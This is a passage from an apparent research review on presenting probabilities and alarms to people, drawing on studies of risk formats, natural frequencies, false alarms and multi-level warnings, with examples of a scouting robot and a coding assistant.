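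Pictures can make a risk feel larger or smaller, depending on whether they show the people who escape harm. Icons showing only the people harmed make a probability seem larger than either a full array, which shows everyone, or the same rate in figures. There is less evidence that they also increase worry. Okan and colleagues found that leaving out the unharmed people has less effect on risk aversion as the probability grows, so it matters most for rare hazards. In seven of twelve findings, a full array makes a probability seem smaller than a number does, while the other five show no difference. Adding a full array to a rate changes almost nothing. Bars make a probability seem larger than full arrays do, but comparisons of bars with plain numbers have conflicting results, and only one usable study compared pie charts with numbers.

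Ancker and colleagues point out that there is no correct level of felt risk, so a form that raises it isn't automatically better. For a hidden hazard with known losses, the action threshold does provide a standard. People often set their thresholds too high, and stating the threshold next to the percentage addresses this without exaggerating every risk. The more alarming "1 in X" form could also prompt people to act sooner, but it would make the 3% after a silent scan seem larger too. A partner who puts on gear because "1 in 33" feels dangerous wastes about 35 seconds on average.

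### What people do, and what they trust

The review by Ancker and colleagues has 282 findings on how large a risk seems or feels but only 67 on behaviour, and most of those record what people said they would do. Two of three findings show that "1 in X" changes intentions more than other numbers do, which the reviewers rate as moderate evidence. Of six comparisons of numbers with graphics, four show no difference, one links a full icon array to more reported condom use, and one links visual formats to a greater willingness to have surgery. These results don't establish that a picture which makes a risk feel larger will also make a partner put on protective gear. The reviewers stress that they found too little evidence to tell whether feeling and action are linked.

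Only 16 findings concern trust. People's trust did not differ between percentages, "1 in X" and other numerical forms, and three studies are too few to show whether people trust numbers or pictures more. The 86 findings on preferences do not consistently rank numbers above graphics or graphics above numbers, so asking users which display they prefer will not settle which one to use. In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's defence department, Chung and Wark (2016) likewise warn that the displays people prefer do not necessarily improve their decisions.

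### Working out a hazard from a test result

Advice to "use frequencies" often confuses two kinds of frequency. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* defines natural frequencies as pairs of whole numbers in the form "a out of b", which would include "3 in 100". Ancker and colleagues use the term only for a set of counts that all come from the same group and together let someone apply Bayes' rule. The large benefits come from this second kind.

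The count of 100 buildings behind the robot's 69% uses natural frequencies in this sense: "Of 100 buildings, 20 are dangerous. The robot gives a warning at 18 of those 20, and at 8 of the 80 safe ones." To find how often a warning is right, the partner only has to divide 18 by 18 + 8. The counts already include the base rate, which people tend to leave out when they reason from percentages.

| People tested | Correct with percentages or probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
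|---|---|---|
| Participants in a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs | 4% | 24% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |

The first row comes from *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the second from *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, and the third from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Some of the medical students' tasks involved two or three pieces of evidence. Natural frequencies helped with those too, though less than with the simplest task, where correct answers rose from 1% to 59%.

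Researchers disagree about how much hope to place in these results. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* uses them to argue that people can reason well about evidence if it comes in a suitable form. It cites a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant from conditional probabilities, and 87% could after learning to translate such probabilities into natural frequencies. But that improvement shows the value of training as well as of the form. Without training, most people in all three rows still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that this was partly because many people turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* concludes that no single aid has worked consistently across tasks, formats and populations.

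If the robot can calculate the 69% itself, it should state it. Even with the best format, partners will make more errors if they have to do the division than if they are given the answer, and Ancker and colleagues advise against making readers calculate. Natural frequencies are more useful on the label of a simple alarm, in training, or when a partner asks why a sensor that is right nine times in ten gives so many false warnings. Like predictive values, the counts depend on the base rate, so in the safer town the label would have to read: "Of 1,000 buildings, 20 are dangerous. The alarm sounds at 18 of those, and at 98 of the 980 safe ones."

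Counts also become clumsy when several tests follow one another. After a second warning at the same 100 buildings, the partner would have to compare 16.2 dangerous buildings with 0.8 of a safe one. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) considers odds as an alternative for such cases. Each warning multiplies the odds, which a machine can easily explain. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4. A warning is nine times as likely from a dangerous building as from a safe one, so one warning makes the odds 9 to 4 and a second, from an independent sensor, makes them 81 to 4, a probability of about 95%.

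### Displays that show a threat at a glance

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) compared a bar with a row of dots for showing uncertainty to people who have to judge a threat quickly. They tested 36 American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. The camouflage blended a friendly pattern with an enemy one, so some figures were much harder to identify than others.

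A simulated recognition system always drew a box around each approaching figure. In some blocks of trials it also showed its current estimate of the probability that the figure was an enemy, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. This estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers expected that showing the probability would reduce errors and that the dots would work best, but they found little evidence that either display affected errors overall.

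With only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. Both displays removed this caution when the figure started far away, which the researchers interpret as greater trust in the machine when the target is hard to see. This trust does not seem to have made the soldiers more accurate. When they called such a figure an enemy, they were wrong 18% of the time with the box alone, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. When they called it a friend, they were wrong 37–39% of the time whichever display they had. These estimates are rough because each comes from a small part of a small experiment.

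Another weakness of ten dots is that the display rounds to the nearest 10%. It shows two filled dots for both 16% and 24%, although the threshold for wearing gear lies between them. Below 5% it shows no filled dots, so a partner whose threshold is 1% could see an empty row when the real probability was 4% and go in unprotected.

In an older experiment by Finger and Bisantz, described by Chung and Wark, participants identified radar contacts as hostile or friendly from icons that blended the two symbols in 13 steps. They made significantly better decisions with the blended icons alone than with a number alone or with both. Chung and Wark suggest that the extra numbers may have overloaded them. Blended icons may suit someone who has to sort a screen full of contacts quickly, but the partner at a single door needs an exact value to compare with a threshold, which an icon doesn't give.

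Some displays use animation to show a probability. A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible outcomes one after another, so a door with a 33% chance of danger would appear red in about one frame in three. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that such plots help people estimate distributions better than error bars do, but Chung and Wark report that moving displays generally led to worse decisions than still ones. Rare hazards are especially easy to miss in an animation. At ten independent frames a second, a 3% hazard would not appear in 74% of one-second glances.

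Dots are more informative when the unknown is a quantity, such as the concentration of gas behind the door. The display can place 20 dots along a scale, each standing for a 5% chance, with more dots where the true concentration is more likely to be. If seven dots lie above the safe limit, the chance of dangerous gas is 35%. A hazard that is either present or absent has no such scale, so its dots only repeat the percentage.

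### Very small probabilities

If a coding assistant is about to run a command with a 0.5% chance of erasing files its user still needs, it could describe the risk as 5 in 1,000 or 50 in 10,000. In two experiments by Yamagishi, people's feelings about a risk depended more on the first number than on the second, so 50 in 10,000 might worry them more than 5 in 1,000. But most of the other studies that Ancker and colleagues review found no effect of the denominator. In one of them, icon arrays with larger denominators raised worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones. People also remember rates less well when the denominator is 5,000 or 10,000, mainly because they forget the denominator. A sensible rule is to use the smallest denominator that gives whole numbers for every risk in the message, and to use it throughout.

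There is moderate evidence that stories about people who suffered a side effect make the side effect seem more likely, and that stories can change what people intend to do. If the assistant gives a risk of 0.5% and adds a story about a user who lost a year's work, the story may influence people more than the figure does. A representative set of stories would include 199 in which nothing happened for each one in which a user lost work.

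Comparing a small risk with a familiar one, such as the chance of a car accident, usually does not change how likely the small risk seems. In one study, though, such comparisons helped less numerate readers tell different levels of risk apart. In another, people preferred a probability on its own to a phrase such as "as likely as being struck by lightning".

People tend to feel that a risk is larger when comparisons appear on a logarithmic scale, where each step stands for a tenfold increase. The studies cannot separate the effect of the scale from that of the comparisons. A 0.5% risk sits about 60% of the way along a logarithmic line from one in a million to certainty, but it would fill only one two-hundredth of an ordinary bar. A logarithmic line can show that one small risk is ten times another, but people may mistake a risk's position on the line for its size.

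### When small risks add up

A risk figure depends on the time span it covers. One highly credible study found that people saw the lifetime risk of heart disease as much larger than the ten-year risk, but the lifetime figure was larger. In another study, describing a risk as one case every 3,500 years made it seem less threatening and weakened people's intention to act.

If the coding assistant runs 100 commands, each with an independent 0.5% chance of erasing needed files, the chance that none of them does is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 39%.

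| Number of commands | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

Multiplying 0.5% by 100 gives 50%, which means an average of half a loss per 100 commands. The chance of at least one loss is lower, at 39%, because some runs contain more than one. The 39% figure assumes that the commands cause losses independently. If a single wrong setting would make all 100 commands harmful, the chance of any loss is only 0.5%, but every command would then do damage.

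The right figure to state depends on what the precaution covers. Suppose each of 100 planned commands has a 0.5% chance of erasing a folder, which can be lost only once. The chance of losing it during the session is about 39%, so a backup that protects it throughout is worth making if it is less than 39% as much trouble as the loss would be. A check that protects against only one command is worth making if it is less than 0.5% as much trouble as the loss. An assistant that states only the smaller figure may lead its user to skip a worthwhile backup. Hill and Brase found that people calculated accumulated risks better from rates with a common denominator than from probabilities, but the assistant can do the calculation itself and report both results: "This command has a 0.5% chance of erasing files you need. Over the 100 commands planned, the chance is about 39%."

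### Which form for which purpose

| Purpose | Form | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one hazard with a threshold | Whole percentage | Health studies, which disagree, and the road-salting game; the choice is partly an inference |
| Compare several hazards | Rates with the same denominator, or full icon arrays with grouped symbols | Health studies alone |
| Show a small risk without exaggerating it | Percentage or rate, with a full icon array if there is room | Health studies alone |
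| Avoid inflating felt risk | No "1 in X" and no affected-only icons | Health studies alone |
| Explain what a warning means when the machine cannot calculate it | Natural frequencies | Medical tasks and studies of managers |
| Sort many possible threats on a screen | Icons that blend "hostile" and "friendly" | One military-style experiment |
| Judge one approaching threat | No clear choice between a bar and ten dots | One experiment with soldiers |
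| Decide about a repeated action | Percentage for one action and for the whole series | Arithmetic, with one health finding on how people calculate the total |

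## How many warning levels to use, and the cost of false alarms

An alarm that can only sound or stay silent shows only whether the probability of a hazard has passed a cutoff. Designers usually set that cutoff very low so that the alarm misses as few hazards as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, observe that most of the resulting alarms are false.

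The example robot's sensor shows how quickly this happens. Suppose its designers lower the cutoff without improving the sensor:

| Hazards that trigger a warning | Safe buildings that trigger one | Warnings that are real, if 20% of buildings are dangerous | Warnings that are real, if 2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 16% |
| 95% | 18% | 57% | 10% |
| 99% | 41% | 38% | 5% |

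The low cutoff increases the number of false warnings per real one, and the increase is larger when the hazard is rare. In the safer town, a robot that catches 99% of hazards gives about 20 false warnings for every real one.

As with the road-salting advice, most warnings can be false even when the cutoff is right. But people who have experienced many false alarms may stop responding to the real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

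### Slower, fewer or no responses

LeClerc reviews several forms of the effect. Some people respond later. Some respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be real, which is called probability matching. Others respond to every alarm or to none.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, observed matching in a simulated chemical plant. Their 56 participants ordered chemicals while an alarm checked containers of the finished product. The sensor was equally good for everyone, but the researchers varied how often containers were faulty, so that each group had 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% real alarms. Nobody could check a container before deciding whether to repair it. People answered over 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% were real. In the other groups, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share they believed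 to be real.

Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were weighing costs and benefits, but matching, or responding to alarms as often as they are real, is a poor way to do so. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so repairing a container made sense only if the alarm was more than 50% likely to be real. Someone whose alarms were real 30% of the time would have been right in 70% of cases by ignoring them all, but in only 58% by responding to a random 30% of them. People who can't tell real alarms from false ones do better to respond to all of them if the probability that an alarm is real is above the action threshold, and to none if it is below.

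In the scouting task, if a warning is real 30% of the time, it is best to wear gear after every such warning and lose 40 seconds each time. A partner who matches the probability would wear gear after only three in ten of these warnings and lose about 50 seconds per warning on average.

People's trust in the alarms did not explain their behaviour. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were real, and higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey think the ratings reflected how predictable the alarms were; an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict.

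### When false alarms make people doubt silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance. They should reduce only compliance, because a false alarm is not direct evidence about whether silence is safe. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid sounded in all 40 out-of-range trials but also in 32 of the other 40. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the out-of-range trials.

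Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed failures. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. More surprisingly, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, even in trials where nothing failed and the aid stayed silent. Their aid never missed a failure, so they didn't need to watch the gauge until the alarm sounded.

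Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alerts may disrupt attention, false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, or people may look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. The third is quite plausible because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a few seconds of silence at the start of a trial usually meant that an alert was coming, not that all was well. The experiment therefore shows that frequent false alarms take attention away from other work, but it doesn't necessarily show that people disbelieve an all-clear.

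The stakes may matter too. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students glanced at blurred grids of digits, heard from an aid whether each grid contained a 3, and could give up two points to look again. When the task was described as cancer screening, students with a false-alarm-prone aid often rechecked both its alarms and its all-clears. They rechecked much less when the task was described as sorting two kinds of tissue. But that version also replaced the red and green signals with two shades of blue, so the color change may explain part of the difference.

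False alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. One group of 12 had an alert that gave as many false alarms as misses. Another 12 had an alert with a lower cutoff, which gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better. About 70% of its alerts were real, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare hazards, where the share of real alerts may be far below 50%.

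### Alarms with several levels

If people ignore many alerts, designers can help them ignore the ones least likely to signal a real hazard. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each standing for a different probability of hazard. It might show green for normal, yellow for a possible hazard and red for a probable one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a signal. They concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to the load on it. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the alarms improved detection when tracking was difficult but had no effect on tracking itself.

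In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a binary alarm with a likelihood alarm that had two levels of alert. Both began to give alerts at the same cutoff. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, give the response rates:

| Alert | Alerts that were real | Alerts people answered |
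|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 43% | 70% |
| Likelihood alarm, high level | 88% | 99% |
| Likelihood alarm, low level | 29% | 31% |

People with the likelihood alarm answered only 47% of all alerts, a smaller share than people with the binary alarm, but most of the alerts they ignored were false. If people could not tell real alerts from false ones at the same warning level, these rates imply that out of 68 alerts, 29 of them real, the binary group would answer about 20 real and 27 false alerts, and the likelihood group about 19 real and 13 false. The extra level would roughly halve the number of false alerts people answer, without helping them catch more hazards.

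The likelihood alarm also worked better than the binary alarm when people could check the underlying data. Checking improved decisions about alerts with both alarms, but it worsened performance on people's other task only with the binary alarm.

### Two, three and four stages

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then asked whether another level would help. They counted the "normal" state as a stage, so a binary alarm has two. In the same chemical-plant simulation, 44 students each had an alarm with two, three or four stages. The base rate was 30%, and each alarm gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The students first practised with feedback and learned how often each kind of alert was real. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals and lost two for each wrong decision about a container.

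The last three columns below are calculations from the average number of alerts answered, and they leave out hazards that the alarm itself missed.

| Stages | Alerts answered (share real) | Real hazards answered | Needless repairs | Real hazards ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38 of 68 (43%) | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Three | 16 of 16 red (88%), 12 of 52 yellow (29%) | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Four | 16 of 16 red (88%), 12 of 18 amber (50%), 1 of 34 yellow (18%) | 20 | 9 | 9 |

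Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer again with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ significantly between the alarms. They were slightly less frequent on average with four stages, but a test with only about 15 students per group could easily fail to confirm such a small drop.

The fourth stage would not have helped someone who calculated perfectly. Since either kind of error lost students two points, the best policy with both likelihood alarms was to answer only the red alerts, which gives a minimum of 17 errors. Amber alerts were exactly at the 50% threshold, so answering them made no difference. The four-stage group came close to the minimum because they almost stopped answering yellow alerts. With three stages, students still answered 12 yellow alerts, most of which were false.

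Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students may have reduced the four stages to two, treating yellow like green and amber like red. In that case, a binary alarm with a higher cutoff would work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* by comparing three-stage and four-stage alarms with low-cutoff and high-cutoff binary alarms. Only the four-stage alarm and the high-cutoff binary alarm helped people distinguish hazards from normal cases better than the low-cutoff alarm did. People with the high-cutoff alarm also missed the fewest hazards, although that alarm itself missed more than the others.

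The counts from the student experiment suggest how this is possible. A binary alarm that sounded only for amber and red would have given 34 alerts, of which 23 (68%) were real. People who answered 90% of those alerts would catch about 21 of the 30 hazards, while students with the low-cutoff alarm caught 16. But someone who answered every alert from the low-cutoff alarm would catch 29, so raising the cutoff prevents misses only because people ignore so many of the low-cutoff alerts.

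Other experiments found no benefit from extra levels. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots detected conflicts no better with a "maybe" alert, and in one of the two experiments their tracking was worse. They had to look at the traffic display after any alert to decide which way to turn, so the extra level may have saved them little work. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, likewise found no advantage over a binary alarm when they made checking take more effort. Extra levels seem most useful when people can decide from the level alone, or can easily check only the uncertain alerts.

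### Fewer false alarms, or a stated probability

Designers who worry about the cry-wolf effect can raise the cutoff, or keep it and tell people how likely the hazard is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared these remedies in the later version of the road-salting game, with its 20% threshold. LeClerc's dissertation gives the design. The 388 students who took part made decisions for 60 nights, 18 of which had frost. The program's advice to salt began at a different probability for each group:

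| Advice to salt began at | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Expected daily cost of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $963 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $920 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $963 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,138 |

Decisions were worse at both extremes. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms had no significant effect on decisions or on how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost improved decisions and led people to follow the advice more often.

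The table helps to explain why raising the cutoff achieved so little. Moving it from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms, but six in ten warnings were still false, and four more frosts came without a warning. At 40%, following the advice would have cost more than salting every night, which cost $1,000. The experiment covered only false-alarm rates between 53% and 68%, so it can't show what would happen if nearly all warnings were right or nearly all were wrong.

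In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) separated the effects of advice and probability more fully. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The loss happened in half the rounds on average, but its probability varied between rounds. Protection cost some students 25 tokens and others 75, which made their action thresholds 25% and 75%. Each of eight groups of 30 students saw the probability for the round, a recommendation, both or neither.

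| Information for each round | Bought protection when it was worthwhile, at 25 tokens | Bought protection when it was worthwhile, at 75 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 22% |
| Recommendation | 87% | 62% |
| Probability | 78% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Without any information about the round, the best default was to buy protection when it cost 25 tokens and to take the risk when it cost 75. Recommendations were better at keeping people to that default, and probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it. The scouting partner's default is to go in without gear, because the 20% base rate is below the threshold for using it, so following a warning means departing from the default. The 75-token results are therefore the closer match, although gear costs less relative to an injury than protection did at that price.

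False alarms made students less willing to depart from the default, especially when they saw only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok think a recommendation seems more certain than it is, so people count a bad outcome against it. When they stop trusting it, they go back to what they would have done without a forecast. Explaining how the recommendation followed from the costs and the probability was a poor substitute for showing the probability itself, which agrees with LeClerc's earlier result.

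Bolton and Katok compared a probability alone with a probability plus advice, which no salting experiment did, and found that adding the advice made no significant difference in any comparison. Combining the two can still help a designer who doesn't know people's defaults, because the combination came within six percentage points of the better single message in both columns.

### Why experience can outweigh a stated risk

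People often give too much weight to a small chance of a bad outcome when they read about it in a description of a single gamble, but tend to give it too little when they learn about it through repeated experience. LeClerc cites research on this "description-experience gap" and suggests that repeated false alarms may widen it.

Simple probability accounts for part of the gap. If each building has a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 60% of people who enter ten buildings will meet no danger. At 1%, about 60% will meet none in 50 buildings. Most of these people have therefore never met the hazard, while each precaution took time. Remembering ten safe buildings can make a robot's 5% warning at the next one less convincing.

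Those ten safe doors are weak evidence that the risk is below 5%. A person would get through ten doors safely about 90% of the time if the risk were 1%, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%. That result is only 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk, so it should hardly change a well-supported estimate. An agent could add its wider record to the warning: "Of the last 200 buildings where I reported about 5%, ten were dangerous." None of the salting or token experiments tested such a sentence, but it would give people a larger sample than their own.

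False alarms don't always make people ignore later warnings. LeClerc also cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would evacuate again in later emergencies, or did so. People may tolerate false alarms better when they can see why they happened, as when a storm changes course at the last moment. A robot can therefore explain its false alarms to its partner, for example by saying that it mistook cleaning fluid for a chemical weapon.

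### Short alerts when time is limited

Every alert also takes time to hear, which matters when several hazards arise together. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers and had to click on any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and included three or four problems. A briefing beforehand had described either most of these problems or only a few.

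A voice assistant helped in one of two ways. The ordinary version named each problem in full, in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other version used a model of what the person already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this version might say just "battery low" and use the time saved to report something new.

| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant fitted to the listener |
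|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems detected after a sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems detected after a full briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Alerts given for problems not in the briefing | 38.3% | 94.1% |

The difference after a full briefing was not significant. People understood the shortened alerts nearly as well as the full ones, finding a correct problem 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the full ones. The short alerts averaged 1.7 seconds and the full ones 2.8 seconds. People did not report that the fitted assistant was more demanding.

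Das and colleagues caution that shorter wording may not be the cause, because their assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when. The choice of problems probably mattered a lot. The ordinary assistant gave no alerts for the 332 problems that arose late in a scene, and people caught 47% of them. The fitted assistant gave alerts for 83% of late problems, and people caught 90%.

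The researchers controlled the briefing, so they knew what each person had heard, an advantage that a real robot may lack. The study's assistant also gave only true alerts. When a short alert could refer to three problems, people caught only 73% of them. A scouting robot can therefore leave out the building's name if its partner is standing at the door, but not if the partner is choosing between two doors. It can leave out the probability only if the partner has learned what each warning level means.

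### Setting levels from action thresholds

A level is useful if it leads somebody to do something different. Suppose the gear prevents 80% of injuries, so that it is worth wearing above 28%. The partner can also wait for a team with a blast shield, which costs 60 seconds and prevents all injuries. Wearing gear costs 40 + 36*p* seconds on average, where *p* is the probability of danger, so waiting becomes the better choice when *p* is above 20/36, or about 56%. These two thresholds divide the scale into three levels:

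| Probability of danger | Level | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28% | Green | "About 10%. Gear isn't worth the delay." |
| 28% to 56% | Amber | "About 40%. Put your gear on." |
| Above 56% | Red | "About 80%. Wait for the shield team." |

A designer can apply the same method to other hazards in these steps:

1. List the actions people can take and find the probability at which each becomes the better choice. If they have only one precaution and agree on its costs, two levels are enough.
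2. Put the boundaries at those probabilities, not at fixed sensor readings. When the team moves to a safer town, the same reading will then lead to a lower level.
3. If people have different thresholds, add a boundary where a substantial group would change its decision, and show the probability as well. Someone with a 1% threshold should wear gear even at green in this example, and the colour alone would mislead them.
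4. Work out how many alerts each level will produce and what share of them will be real. Tell people these figures in advance, so that they expect six in ten amber warnings to be false if the average probability at amber is 40%.
5. Give the action with each level. The students who answered one yellow alert in 34 were right to ignore the rest, but a partner with the same habit would be in danger if yellow meant "put your gear on".
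6. Count how often people act at each level during a trial run. If they treat two levels alike when the right actions differ, change the message. If the right actions are the same for everybody, merge the levels.
7. Raise a cutoff above the action threshold only if people still ignore the alerts after seeing the probability, and only if the hazards they would then catch outnumber those the alarm would no longer report.

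## Saying what the estimate rests on so that people can add what they know

Outside the doctor's office, the scouting robot's partner may hear voices, notice a broken window or remember what they found next door. If the robot reports a 33% chance of danger and nothing else, the partner can't tell whether it has already taken these things into account. They may count the same evidence twice, or leave out evidence that the robot never had.

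### Voices that both of them heard

Suppose 20% of buildings are dangerous, so the odds of danger start at 1 to 4. The robot's camera finds no gunmen, which halves the odds. Its microphone then picks up a suspicious conversation, which is four times as likely in a dangerous building as in a safe one. The odds are now 1/4 × 1/2 × 4 = 1/2, which is a probability of 33%.

The partner has heard the same conversation through the door. If they treat the robot's report and what they heard as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and get 2 to 1, or 67%. The correct figure is still 33%, because the robot's estimate already includes that conversation.

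People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and fail to add evidence that the robot lacks. If the microphone is switched off, the robot has only the camera image and reports 11%. A partner who hears the voices should raise that to 33%, but one who assumes the robot heard them too will stay at 11%.

| What the partner noticed | Robot's figure | Correct figure | Partner's mistake | Partner's figure |
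|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices that the robot also heard | 33% | 33% | Counts them again | 67% |
| Voices that the robot did not hear | 11% | 33% | Assumes the robot counted them | 11% |
| No gunmen at the window, as the camera also found | 33% | 33% | Counts this again | 20% |

Counting the voices twice doubles the apparent danger, but the partner puts on the gear either way because both figures are above the 22% threshold. With either of the other two mistakes, the partner goes in unprotected and loses an average of 60 seconds instead of 40.

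Evidence seldom overlaps completely. The microphone might have mistaken a fan for speech, and a partner who clearly hears voices rules that out. What the partner hears then deserves some extra weight, but less than a second, separate conversation would. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes the same distinction for human experts. If two experts read the same articles and reach different conclusions, their estimates are not independent evidence, and it is sensible to choose a figure between them.

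### Observations or a number

A robot can prevent these mistakes by reporting what it observed. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) gives a sample message in which the robot has found no chemical weapons and no armed gunmen, but adds, "My microphone picked up a suspicious conversation." A partner who heard the conversation knows from this that the robot heard it too. They still don't know how likely danger is, because the robot doesn't say how much weight the conversation deserves.

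Observations and confidence figures helped people about equally in the 2016 scouting experiment, but only when the robot reported all three of its sensors. Wang and colleagues had first tried a message that covered the chemical sensor and the camera and left out the microphone. With the faulty camera, the results were:

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
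| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 |

The two-sensor message was no better than the bare verdict. A partner could learn from it that the camera sometimes missed gunmen, but not at which doors, so the only safe policy was to wear gear everywhere. The microphone helped people tell the doors apart, because a hostile conversation could reveal gunmen the camera had missed.

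The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor message in a second round of the study and also removed a sentence about protective gear to shorten the text. But a shorter message is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points in mission success. An observation is useful if it separates cases where the verdict is right from cases where it is wrong, and a long list of readings may not do that.

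Observations should have a clearer advantage for repairs, since a confidence figure doesn't show which part is faulty. Wang and colleagues were concerned that people who received such figures still felt they understood how the robot made its decisions. In the 2018 experiment, students had to name the faulty part, but no group received observations, so the experiment could not measure how much observations help.

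| What the partner wants to do | Probability alone | Observations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to wear gear | Compare it with the threshold | Guess how much each reading matters |
| Avoid counting evidence twice | Not possible | Check whether the robot reported the same thing |
| Discount a reading known to be wrong | Not possible, as the reading is hidden | Possible, but only roughly |
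| Find a faulty sensor | Notice that something is wrong | See which sensor disagrees with what was inside |

A message can give the estimate with and without its most important observation: "I estimate a 33% chance of danger. Without the conversation I heard, it would be 11%." Suppose the partner speaks the language and recognises the conversation as a radio play. If the play is as likely to be heard in a safe building as in a dangerous one, they can discard the conversation, take 11% as their estimate and go in without gear. They could not have made this correction if the message had given only the 33%.

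The robot should also state its starting assumption, for the same reason. It assumed that one building in five is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, and its readings doubled those odds to 1 to 2. If the partner knows that half the buildings on this street are dangerous, the odds should start at 1 to 1 and end at 2 to 1, or 67%. The partner can make that correction only if the robot has told them what it assumed.

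Wang and colleagues also wrote a template for a sensor's weaknesses: "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." This is useful in training or for repairs, but at a door the partner would have to work out the chance that gunmen are inside. If 20% of buildings contain gunmen and the camera never gives a false alarm, that chance is 7% when the camera detects none, and few partners could calculate that in their heads.

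### Describing the choice that may be wrong

The clearest recent evidence that a description helps people catch a machine's mistakes comes from a puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The study used recordings in which a person, the Helper, told an AI model, the Worker, how to rebuild a pattern of four blocks. Only the Helper could see the pattern, and only the Worker could see the 24 similar-looking pieces. If the Helper asked for "the pink piece" and several pieces were pink, the Worker could easily place the wrong one. This uncertainty about which object a description means is called referential uncertainty.

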